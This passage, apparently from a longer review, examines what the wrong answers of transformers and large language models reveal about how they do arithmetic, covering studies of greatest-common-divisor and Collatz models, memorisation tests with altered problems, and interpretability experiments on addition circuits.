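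## Can wrong answers alone reveal a whole algorithm?

When general language models add, their errors are evidence about one step, the carry, and there are two competing accounts of that step. Small models trained on a single kind of calculation can be much easier to work out. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to find the largest number that divides two others exactly (for 8 and 12, this is 4). Charton compared the models' answers with the questions and found three rules that predict nearly every answer, right or wrong.

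### A list of divisors

Each model read and wrote numbers in a single base. A base is the number of different digits available, so base 2 has only 0 and 1, while base 420 has 420 digits, each with its own token. The training program kept generating new random pairs of numbers up to a million, so the models could not just memorise the questions.

The base-10 model answered 84.7% of random pairs correctly but could recognise only 13 of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100. Its score was high because about 61% of random pairs have no common divisor larger than 1. A base-997 model scored 61.3%, although the only one of these divisors it recognised was 1.

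These are Charton's rules:

1. A model gives the same answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same greatest common divisor.
2. The divisors it gets right are products of the primes that divide its base. In base 10, they are 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 multiplied by 1, 5 or 25.
3. For any pair, it answers with the largest number on this list that divides both.

The greatest common divisor of 120 and 180 is 60. The base-10 list has no multiples of 3, and the largest number on it that divides both 120 and 180 is 20, so the model should answer 20. For 60 and 140, the rule also gives 20, which is correct. Other bases have other lists, so for 120 and 180 the rule gives 4 in base 2, 1 in base 11 and 60 in base 30.

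The lists depend on the base because you can test for some divisors by looking only at a number's last digits. In base 10, a number that ends in 0 or 5 is divisible by 5, but testing for divisibility by 3 requires every digit.

The rules also predict each model's score. Two random numbers have the greatest common divisor *k* with probability 6/(π²*k*²). Summing this over every *k* in a model's list gives 6/π², or about 0.608, multiplied by *p*²/(*p*² − 1) for each prime *p* that divides the base. For base 10, this is 0.608 × 4/3 × 25/24, or 84.4%.

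| Base | Primes | Score the rules predict | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 71.2% | 71.7% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% |

Charton's predictions of 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15 come from a formula that combines the primes incorrectly, so the rules fit better than the paper suggests.

With more training, the lists can grow while the rules still hold. A base-1000 model made no visible progress for about 100 rounds of 300,000 examples each. Then, within five rounds, its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. It soon got multiples of 3 right as well, so its answer for 120 and 180 should have changed from 20 to 60.

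### When the rules stopped working

Random pairs of numbers often have a small greatest common divisor and rarely have a large one. Charton also trained models on pairs in which every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 appeared equally often, and the base-10 model's answers became erratic. When the correct answer was 1, 3, 7 or 9, the model answered 1 after training round 266, either 11 or 19 after round 267, and 73 after round 268. Its score on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%.

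But the model still grouped the pairs as before. It treated 1, 3, 7 and 9 alike because none of them is divisible by 2 or 5, and it gave the whole group one answer, or occasionally two. Two procedures could therefore explain the third rule. A model could search a list for the largest divisor that fits, or it could sort pairs into groups and give the most common correct answer in each group. After training on random pairs, both procedures give the same answers, because the most common answer in a group is also the smallest. With balanced training, no answer was the most common, and the model no longer had a stable choice. Charton concludes that the models sort pairs into groups, which the original errors could not have shown.

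With balanced training in base 1000, the model eventually stopped following the rules. At one point, it gave 18 different answers to pairs with a greatest common divisor of 1, none of them more than 13% of the time. It still later learned 95 of the 100 divisors.

### A calculation with two loops

Finding a common divisor is a fairly easy case for this method, because a model can sort the questions into a few groups and give each group one answer. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, chose a function that takes 23.5 million different values over the first 50 million odd numbers. It comes from the Collatz sequence, a famous unsolved puzzle in mathematics, and they call it the long Collatz step. It starts with an odd number *n* and has two loops:

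1. Replace *n* with (3*n* + 1)/2, and repeat until the result is even.
2. Halve the result until it is odd.

Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and the second gives 13. The loops have lengths 3 and 1. If the lengths are *k* and *k*′, the answer is

((3/2)ᵏ × (*n* + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′

The lengths depend on how the number ends in binary. The first length is the number of 1s at the end, so 7, which is 111 in binary, has a first loop of length 3. Charton and Narayanan proved that the second length also depends only on the last few binary digits.

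Researchers trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples with numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32. Many odd bases ended up close to one of a few accuracy levels, such as 55%, 71% or 82%.

The levels recur because the models learned whole classes of numbers at a time. The base-11 model was more than 96% accurate on numbers ending in 001 or 1011 in binary, and less than 1% accurate on any other class. Both loops have length 1 in the first class, and the lengths are 2 and 1 in the second. The first class contains a quarter of odd numbers and the second an eighth, for a total of 37.5%, which is close to the model's overall accuracy of 37.3%.

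Models in different bases also failed on the same numbers. The base-15 and base-17 models each scored about 82%, and they were both right or both wrong on 98% of the test. If their mistakes had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 70%. Models don't learn all arithmetic in separate classes. When the small transformers in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) learned addition, their wrong answers gradually moved closer to the correct ones.

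### Dividing the wrong answer by the right one

The result of a long Collatz step is always odd, but a quarter of the base-27 model's answers were even. These made up 88% of its errors, far more than if it had guessed between odd and even.

To find out why, Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the right one. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two, because the models had halved too few times. For example, when the first loop has length 1, the base-27 model can handle up to three halvings. Starting from 53, the first loop gives 80, and the second halves it four times, giving 40, 20, 10 and 5. A model that stops after three halvings answers 10 instead of 5.

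This explanation also predicts how common such errors are. A second loop is longer than three steps for one number in eight, longer than two for one in four, and so on. Given the loop lengths each model had learned, halving too few times should account for 25% of all answers in base 3, 37.5% in base 11 and 21.9% in base 27. The actual figures were 24.9%, 37.2% and 21.6%.

Other bases had other kinds of failure.

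| What went wrong | Wrong answer divided by right answer | Where | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second loop too short | Exactly 2, 4, 8 and so on | Odd bases | 33% in base 3, 59% in base 11, 67% to 80% in the others |
| Second loop too short, with a small error or a missing last digit | Close to 2, 4, 8 and so on, or that divided by the base | Most even bases | 81% in base 26, 82% in base 22, 78% in base 38 |
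| First loop too short | Close to 2/3, 4/9 and so on, often times a power of two | All but the best bases | Most of the rest, such as 14% in base 26 |
| A few digits wrong | Close to 1 | Best bases | 93% within 3% of the right answer in base 24 |

The small errors in even bases occur because the models correctly learned that answers end in an odd digit. Every answer in the training data was odd, and an odd number in an even base always ends in an odd digit. So instead of exactly twice the right answer, which would be even, a model usually gave an odd number very close to that double.

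When the first loop was longer than any a model had learned, the model usually answered as if that loop had the longest length it had learned and the second loop had length 1. For instance, the base-26 model had learned first loops of up to six steps. When the first loop was longer than that, 82% of the model's errors fitted lengths of 6 and 1, and most of the rest fitted a different wrong pair of lengths.

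Charton and Narayanan report that in over 90% of failures, the models did the right calculation with the wrong loop length. That figure does not describe their best models, such as the one for base 24, which made only 243 errors in 100,000 questions. Nearly all of these errors were on numbers with long first loops, but the answers were too close to the right ones to come from a wrong loop length. One ten-digit answer had only its sixth and seventh digits wrong. Parts of an answer can also be reliable in other tasks. In *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), Charton found that a model that broke down matrices correctly only 70% of the time still got one part of the answer, the eigenvalues, within 1% in 99.6% of cases.

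The errors also don't show that the models run loops. The formula above gives the same results without repetition, so a model could have learned a separate calculation for each pair of lengths. Charton and Narayanan describe what the models learned as a collection of special cases rather than a general procedure.

### Why the method worked on these models

Each of these models had learned one task from scratch, so its answers could not come from memorized web pages or be affected by other skills. The mathematics was well understood, so researchers could infer a missing step in the first loop from a ratio of 2/3. A program could generate and mark unlimited questions, so even rare errors turned up often enough to study. The trained models gave stable answers, except for the models given balanced training on common divisors. When the answers did not settle a question, the researchers could train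 another model with a different base or different training data.

A large set of possible answers helped too. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained models to decide whether a number is divisible by a square such as 4 or 9. The models received the number's remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes, rather than the number itself. They were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 60.8% for always answering no. There was no ratio to examine because the models could only answer yes or no.

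Lowry-Duda first suspected that the models were reconstructing the number from its remainders, but models trained on parts of that task failed. A new model that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 then scored 70.1%, almost as high as with all 100 remainders. Guessing that every even number is divisible by a square and every odd number is not would score about the same, because about 59% of even numbers are divisible by a square and only 19% of odd numbers are. Lowry-Duda writes that mathematicians had been looking for a way to compute the answer, while the models were only predicting it.

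When researchers test a general language model on arithmetic, they still know the mathematics and can ask unlimited questions. But the model has learned many tasks from text that nobody can fully search. It may recall one answer, estimate another and write out the steps for a third, so its errors can come from several mechanisms at once. Its answers may also vary between attempts, and outside researchers usually can't retrain it to test an idea. For questions about history or medicine, researchers don't even have known mathematics to work from, so no formula predicts which wrong date a model should give if it skips a step.

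### What the answers leave out

Charton and Narayanan's Collatz paper and Charton's earlier study of common divisors both rely on inputs and outputs, and neither checks its account inside the models. In *Mathematical Discovery*, a set of slides about the Collatz work, Charton still asks whether researchers could probe the models' internal activity.

The answers do not show how a model that reads numbers in base 27 can sort them by their binary endings. Charton and Narayanan asked whether the models first convert each number to binary. They trained 108 models to convert between bases, and only 8 reached 98% accuracy, all in cases where one base was a multiple of the other. They consider the idea refuted, but the models need only the last few binary digits, which may be easier to find than the whole number.

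Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the models first find the loop lengths and then calculate. When Charton and Narayanan trained odd-base models to give only the two lengths, the models always answered 1 and 1 and scored 25%. Models of the same size had scored up to 88.6% on the full calculation, which depends on those lengths. Charton and Narayanan suspect that training gets stuck on this answer because at least one of the two numbers is right 75% of the time.

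Charton and Narayanan also conclude that the loops are harder to learn than the arithmetic. That conclusion may depend on having hundreds of millions of examples. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) trained models on a single Collatz step, which has no loops, using at most 64,000 numbers. In bases 8 and 16, models with slightly too few examples made more errors when a carry could pass through several digits in a row.

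Looking inside a model would not easily show which algorithm it uses. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a probe could perfectly read the last binary digits of a number from an untrained base-8 network. The last digit of a number in base 8 determines its last three binary digits, so finding them inside a model does not show that it learned anything.

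Even a formula that predicts almost every answer may not describe the steps a model takes. Networks can learn to add hours on a clock face by either of two internal algorithms, according to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024). In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained models to find a chosen digit of a number after converting it to another base. The models were right 99.83% of the time, and probes could read the intermediate results of the usual formula from the place where the models process the choice of digit. They then replaced the signals from that place to the answer with signals from a different question. The answer stayed the same when the other question had a different number or base, but almost always changed to match when it asked for a different digit. The signals carried the choice of digit to the rest of the model, but not the intermediate results that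 the probes had read.

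## Can errors tell memorised answers from computed ones?

A general language model, unlike Charton's models, could have memorised its answers from the web. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, show what pure memorising looks like in a small model. They trained a transformer on 12,288 of the 16,384 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 127, written in binary, and kept the rest for testing. The model learned to add within 50 passes through the data and made almost no mistakes on the test sums. They then replaced the correct answers with random ones, so that the model could only memorise. After 1,000 passes, it reproduced 87.8% of the training answers but had made no progress on the test sums.

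The clearest test of recall is a problem the model has never seen. For most language models, outsiders can't check which problems the training text contained, so researchers look instead for errors that a remembered answer would cause.

### Giving the answer to the familiar version

A person who remembers the answer to a well-known problem may give it even when someone has slightly changed the problem, an error called an *answer intrusion*. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models for this error on 279 difficult competition problems, with a few words changed in each so that the original method no longer worked and the answer was different. Accuracy fell by 10 to 25 percentage points for most models, and a minority of the errors were intrusions.

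| Model | Errors on altered problems | Errors that gave the original answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 61 | 10 | 16.4% |
| o1-mini | 60 | 9 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 183 | 17 | 9.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 171 | 13 | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 251 | 18 | 7.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 246 | 7 | 2.8% |

Across all 18 models, 215 of 3,309 errors (6.5%) were intrusions. The share is highest for some of the strongest models, but these models did not give the old answer more often. Llama 3.1 8B gave it 18 times and o1-mini 9 times. o1-mini's share is higher because it made far fewer other errors.

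In one of the original problems, the task is to find the chance that three people chosen from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered problem, the three people give presentations in order, and the task is to find the chance that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned that the three must be sitting together, worked out the chance of that, and answered 1/12.

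In this example, a model that overlooks the change and solves the old problem from scratch gives the same answer as a model that remembers it, so an intrusion is weaker evidence of recall than it seems. Huang and colleagues compared the models' full solutions and found only one case where a model wrote the same text for both versions. They conclude that models mostly ignore or misunderstand the new conditions, or apply a remembered method without checking that it still works. After reading 20 wrong solutions, they estimated that this broader kind of memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, though the small sample makes these estimates rough.

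Huang and colleagues also tried showing models the original problem and its solution before the altered problem. This corrected 24 of o1-mini's wrong answers but made 24 of its correct answers wrong. The new errors resemble error priming in people, although some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway.

### When only the accuracy falls

Many studies of altered problems report how far accuracy fell but not what the wrong answers were. The best known is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in 100 school word problems. In some versions they also added a single clause, which cut accuracy by up to 65%. They suggested that models might be matching patterns from their training data.

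Later work suggests that conclusion is too broad. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalyses the effect of the new names and numbers in 20 models and finds a statistically significant fall in only 8. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the fall in several models. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 problems and reports that only one of the models tested, GPT-4o-mini, collapsed when distracting material was added.

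A model might also treat an alteration as a typo and answer the question the user seems to have meant. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) considers this possibility. Scores fell by more than half on average when researchers subtly changed elementary problems, and telling the models that the problems were correct helped only a little.

### Turning a problem around

*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed maths problems so that the original answer became part of the question. If the original problem says that 3 boxes hold 4 apples each and asks for the total, the reversed problem gives the total of 12 and asks how many apples are in each box. A model that answers 12 has repeated a number given in the question.

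Twenty open models did this on 0.2% to 5.7% of the reversed problems, depending on the benchmark. These are shares of all answers, so they aren't comparable with the shares of errors in the table above. The 5.7% comes from a crude version of the test that left the original question in the text next to the new one. When Zhao and colleagues rewrote problems from the same benchmark to ask only the new question, the rate was 1.4%, so much of the 5.7% probably came from confusing wording.

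Intrusions were rarer on newer benchmarks. This is consistent with memorisation, because older problems have had more time to get into training data, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence suggestive.

One example is more convincing. A model correctly worked out −1, stated that a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote 100 − |−1| = 20. The correct result is 99, but 20 was the answer to the original problem. Solving the wrong problem would not explain a false calculation that ends at the original answer. However, only 2% to 27% of the intrusions, depending on the benchmark, contained inconsistent arithmetic.

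### Changing the rules instead of the problem

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, gave models simple sums but changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making + mean multiplication. The models had to infer the new rule from examples. The paper calls a wrong answer a *reversion error* if it would be right under ordinary arithmetic, and a *novel error* if it is wrong under both sets of rules.

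After eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 28.8% when the familiar signs had swapped meanings and 96.4% when a meaningless letter stood for each operation. The model could clearly learn what a new sign meant, so the old meanings of the familiar signs must have caused most of the difficulty. But a model makes the same reversion error whether it recalls that 123 + 10 = 133 or computes it. These errors are evidence that the model has memorised what + means, but they don't show whether it has memorised the sum.

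The highest rate of intrusions comes from a test of counting in images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to count features of altered images, such as the legs on a three-legged chicken or the stripes in a four-striped Adidas logo. The models had made no mistakes on the unaltered images. On the altered ones, they were right 17% of the time and gave the familiar answer 75.7% of the time, so about nine in ten errors were intrusions.

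Recall is a more natural explanation here, because counting the chicken's legs gives three. But the average also includes grids of dots and lines that Vo and colleagues invented, in which one cell broke the pattern. Models often answered as if that cell matched its neighbours. That answer could not have come from their training data, so some of the intrusions came from elsewhere in the image.

Models can also apply a familiar style of reasoning where it doesn't fit. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes questions that look like riddles but have a straightforward answer. Nine recent models looked for a trick in 49.7% of them, compared with 82.7% of real riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to literal reasoning when it should have. The paper suggests that models may be retrieving answers, but a tendency to look for tricks whenever a question is written like a riddle would produce the same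 result.

### Errors on rare inputs and drift towards common outputs

If a model relies on memory, it should do best on whatever appeared most often in its training text. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi and colleagues counted how often each number appeared in the training text of GPT-J, an open model. GPT-J was much more accurate on common numbers. On some tasks, its accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth.

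*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) reports a similar effect of common outputs. GPT-4 was asked to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the original text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although both require the same steps. In a 2024 follow-up, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% on the most likely messages to 47% on the least likely.

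Unfamiliar numbers can also disrupt the reasoning around a calculation. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes an experiment that replaced the numbers in 100 school problems with larger ones, up to ten million, without changing the method of solution. Gemma 2 2B made logical errors, such as leaving out a step, on 38.5% of the problems with the largest numbers, compared with 24.3% when the new numbers were as short as the originals. The reasoning model o3-mini stayed at about 5%, but the average length of its answers rose from 288 tokens to 580, partly because large numbers take more tokens to write.

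None of these effects separates recall from computation very well. A model that has seen a number more often has had more chances to memorise its products, but also more practice computing with it. People are faster on small multiplication problems for a similar mix of reasons.

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) traces each wrong token to the remembered pattern that most influenced it. When OLMo 7B worked on applied mathematics problems, this was most often a pattern involving the words just before the error (57% of wrong tokens on ordinary problems and 42% on rare ones). But the method assigns every wrong token to one of three kinds of memory, so these figures can't show how many errors had nothing to do with memory.

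### Right answers that follow from wrong steps

When a model writes out its steps, a correct result may not follow from them. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues represented multi-step problems as networks of intermediate results and sorted each result into one of four classes. Suppose a model works out 27 × 14 by adding 27 × 4 = 108 and 27 × 10 = 270. It could write the final sum in any of these ways:

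| Class | Final sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 108 + 270 = 378 | The inputs and the step are right |
| Local error | 108 + 270 = 388 | The inputs are right, but the step is wrong |
| Propagation error | 98 + 270 = 368 | The step is right, but an input is wrong |
| Restoration error | 98 + 270 = 378 | The result is right but does not follow from the inputs |

A propagation error is good evidence that the model used the numbers it had written down. A restoration error suggests that 378 came from somewhere else, possibly memory. The model might also have estimated the product separately, or made two mistakes that cancelled out. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models solve such problems largely by matching parts of them to calculations seen in training.

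More recent evidence suggests that when a model reaches a correct answer through faulty working, the errors usually don't undermine its argument for that answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Eight were in a line of reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation mistakes too small to change the conclusion. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer.

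In one of these two, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because it based its answer on the amplitude, which also goes down. The answer was correct by luck, which is common when there are only two possible answers. Luck would be a poor explanation for a model that reached 378 from the wrong inputs, because it could have written hundreds of other numbers.

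### Which digits of a product are wrong

Multiplication gives a separate clue, because some digits of a product are much easier to work out than others. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* reports how much probability Llama 2 and Mistral gave to the correct first and last digits. The last digit should be easy, since it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. These are the averages for products of two five-digit numbers:

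| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit when given all the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 86% | 13% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 22% | 55% |

The paper explains the first digit by rounding, which is neither recalling the product nor computing it in full. The model's failure on the last digit is more puzzling. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, it needs only 2 × 2 = 4, which it could easily remember or compute, so the failure is not evidence for either method.

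Part of the failure may come from the models ending the answer too early. After five digits of that answer, both Llama models were most likely to stop rather than give a sixth. A five-digit answer would count as missing the last digit even if it ended in 4. The paper suggests a different explanation, that a model may detect that its earlier digits are wrong and continue in the same way. This would explain why supplying the correct digits helps.

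Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found a different pattern of errors after fine-tuning two models on up to 64,800 multiplications. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time. For longer numbers, accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, the same as random guessing.

Deng and colleagues explain this by counting how many digits of the question a model needs for each digit of the answer. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the final 2 depends only on 8 × 9 = 72. The 7 before it depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried from 72. They conclude that models learn the easiest shortcuts first and never learn the general method.

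This pattern is good evidence that the model isn't recalling whole products. If it were, it should get the middle digits right as often as the first and last ones. There are also about 8 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so the training examples could have covered only a tiny fraction of them.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on a rule that multiplied every product by 2, 4 or 8. With a factor of 4, for example, the answer to 13 × 10 became 520. Test accuracy stayed within four percentage points of its level for ordinary multiplication. This also suggests that the models were not relying on products remembered from earlier training, which should have made the false answers much harder to learn.

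### The same sums alone and inside word problems

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* also argues for memorisation. It found that nine models could solve many of the sums they had missed in word problems when given those sums alone. The paper suggests that models mostly remember arithmetic from training text in which sums appear alone, and that they recall it less well in the middle of a story.

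The model would get some of the missed sums right on a second attempt anyway, and this could account for the whole improvement. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right, with or without a word problem, and small differences in wording determine which ones it misses. If researchers retest only the misses, the model will get about 90% of them right, even though the word problems didn't lower its accuracy. A fair comparison would also retest the sums it got right, and would put the missed sums into other word problems.

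If models remember sums that they have seen alone, posing a sum alone should help less when the numbers are larger, because any particular large sum is rarer. The paper gives a count for each model without saying whether it covers successes or failures, but its conclusion makes sense only if it counts the sums the model still missed. On that reading, GPT-3.5 Turbo still missed 55.6% of the sums from problems with short numbers and 41.1% of those with numbers from 100 to 1,000. Six of the nine models missed a smaller share of the sums with larger numbers, which is the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation. Some of these percentages come from very few sums, so this is only mild evidence against the researchers' explanation.

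### Removing the weights that support memorisation

Researchers can also damage a model's memory and see what happens to its arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They estimated how sharply the model's average prediction error would rise if they changed its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in a particular direction. Changes in a direction that many texts rely on have a large effect on the average, while changes in a direction that helps the model recite one passage have little effect, because most texts don't use it.

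Removing the directions with little average effect reduced the models' ability to recite memorised passages by about 97%. It barely affected their logical reasoning or their ability to answer questions about a text supplied in the prompt. Their performance on arithmetic and on recalling facts without a text fell to between 66% and 86% of its earlier level.

This result links arithmetic to memory more directly than the error patterns above, but it does not show that the models had stored the sums. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on specialised directions that few other tasks use, whether or not the model has memorised a particular sum. The same edit could therefore also damage a narrow mechanism for computing carries.

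### Two classes or a range?

Models' answers do not seem to fall into two classes, recalled and computed. A model can remember an answer, a single step, a method or the meaning of a sign, and then compute the rest. The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues describe fits neither class.

The cipher task gives the clearest example of a model mixing memory and computation. In 2024, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy analysed how GPT-4 decodes messages when it writes out its steps. It was unusually accurate when the letters had moved 13 places, which suggests memory because that version is common online. It made more errors when decoding required moving the letters further, which suggests noisy computation. It also decoded likely messages more accurately than unlikely ones. All three effects occurred in the same model on the same task, so there would be no single answer to whether it recalled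 or computed.

Psychologists separate errors of recall from errors of calculation partly by counting operand errors, where the answer given is correct for a neighbouring problem, such as 4 × 7 = 21 (the answer to 3 × 7). Nobody seems to have published such a count for language models. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) comes close, with a list of error types compiled by reading two models' mistakes in four-digit multiplication. The list includes wrong carries, single wrong digits and answers that are slightly too high or low, but apparently not operand errors.

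The count would be easy to make with larger numbers. For 34 × 27 = 918, the nearest operand errors are 884, 891, 945 and 952, which differ from 918 by 27 or 34. Only about one in 15 random wrong answers would differ from 918 by a multiple of 27 or 34, so even a modest excess would be noticeable. The odd-or-even pattern that Bolton and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-2B suggests that operand errors would be uncommon in that model. The pattern predicts that wrong answers here would keep the tens digit odd, and only two of these four do.

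## Do these inferences match what is found inside models?

Researchers can check for a suspected bug more directly in a language model whose files are public than Brown and Burton could in a pupil. They can record every number the program computes between the question and the answer, and change those numbers while the program runs. So far they have done this mainly with short sums in small models. The results support some of the inferences from errors and show that others go too far.

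### Reading a model's activity and changing it

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often about thirty. Each token has a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Parts called *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and single units called *neurons* respond to patterns in the resulting lists. To answer "226 − 68 =" correctly, the model needs a final list at the equals sign that makes 158 more likely than any other number.

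A probe can show where the answer first appears. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues' probes could read the correct answer well only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. But a probe can read information that the model does not use, as it did in Gomezjurado Gonzalez's untrained network.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In *ablation*, they switch off a part by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many questions, then check whether the answers get worse. In *activation patching*, they copy activity from one run into another. For example, they save the activity of one attention head while the model computes 21 + 17, then substitute it for that head's activity while the model computes 226 − 68. If the answer depends on what this head carries, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. If nothing changes, either the answer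 did not depend on the head or another part was doing the same job.

### Many rough hints for each answer

Nikankin and colleagues used these methods on four models and all four basic operations to find the *circuit*, the smallest set of parts that can do the task. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the later layers compute the answer. When the researchers replaced all activity outside the Llama 3 8B circuit with averages, the correct answer kept 96% of its usual advantage.

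Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, mattered much for any one arithmetic operation. The researchers plotted when each of these neurons was active and matched 91% of them to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. These patterns are the hints that make up the "bag of heuristics".

Ablation supports this account. The model's accuracy was about 95% before any neurons were switched off. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. The researchers also switched off some of the neurons for all the patterns that a particular problem fits, which lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for other patterns. They could therefore tell from a problem which neurons the model needed to solve it. Each of these neurons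 helps with hundreds of different problems, which would not be the case if the model used a table of stored answers.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Pythia-6.9B, an open model, changes how it does arithmetic during training, as children do when they move from calculating answers to remembering them. They found the same kind of heuristics in every saved version they examined, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic. The model may have relied on something else before then.

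### Which errors should a bag of heuristics produce?

If a model produces an answer because many hints point to it, its wrong answers should fit most of the same hints. For 226 − 68 = 158, a likely mistake would be 168, which, like the right answer, is even, ends in 8 and lies between 150 and 180. The answer 157 is closer but should be less likely, because it is odd and ends in 7. This could explain why most of Llama 3's wrong totals in Levy and Geva's experiment were off by a multiple of 10 or 100.

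The account also predicts that a model will start giving odd answers to problems such as 226 − 68 if researchers remove the neurons that hint at an even result. The ablation experiments did not test either prediction, because they measured how many answers became wrong, not what the wrong answers were.

Nikankin and colleagues asked why the model fails on some problems and not others. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more heuristics on average, which counts against the idea that the model fails because it has too few heuristics for those problems. The heuristics gave the right answer slightly less support on the failed problems. This explains little, since support for the right answer will usually be weaker when the model gets a problem wrong, and it leaves open why the support was weak.

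### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku examines a single sum in more detail. The researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using units with clearer meanings, then traced which of those units contributed to the answer, 95.

In the path that estimated the sum, units for "about 36" and "about 60" activated a unit for sums near 92. In the path for the last digit, a unit for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 favoured answers ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

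So the model seems to have memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5 and used this fact in a computation. The unit for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that contained no written sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the unit with one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" could not explain this, because the reference never mentions 59.

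Interfering with the original sum gave less consistent results. When the researchers suppressed the units for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the units for 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two paths describe most of what happened well, but they do not predict the result of every change.

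The researchers also traced the sum in the conversation where the model wrote that it had carried the 1. They found the same two paths, so the model had not switched to the school method when it had to explain its answer.

Error analysis could easily have led to the same wrong description. A pupil who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 writes 85. A model with these two paths would also write 85 if its estimate came out at 88 instead of 92, because 85 would then be the closest number ending in 5. This would look like a missed carry even though the model never carries. A sum that needs no carry, such as 42 + 31, could separate the two explanations, because the pupil would still get 73 but a model with a bad estimate could write 63 or 83. OpenAI's researchers may have been right that GPT-3's missed carries showed it was computing, but those errors did not show that it was adding in columns.

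### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) starts from how models represent numbers, rather than from neurons as Nikankin and colleagues did. It studies how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these sums right, respectively.

They propose that a model represents a number *a* by its size and by its position on four circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Apart from how strongly each one counts, the representation consists of

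*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

with a cosine and a sine for each *T* in 2, 5, 10 and 100. A single circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which 7, 17 and 27 are directly above one another.

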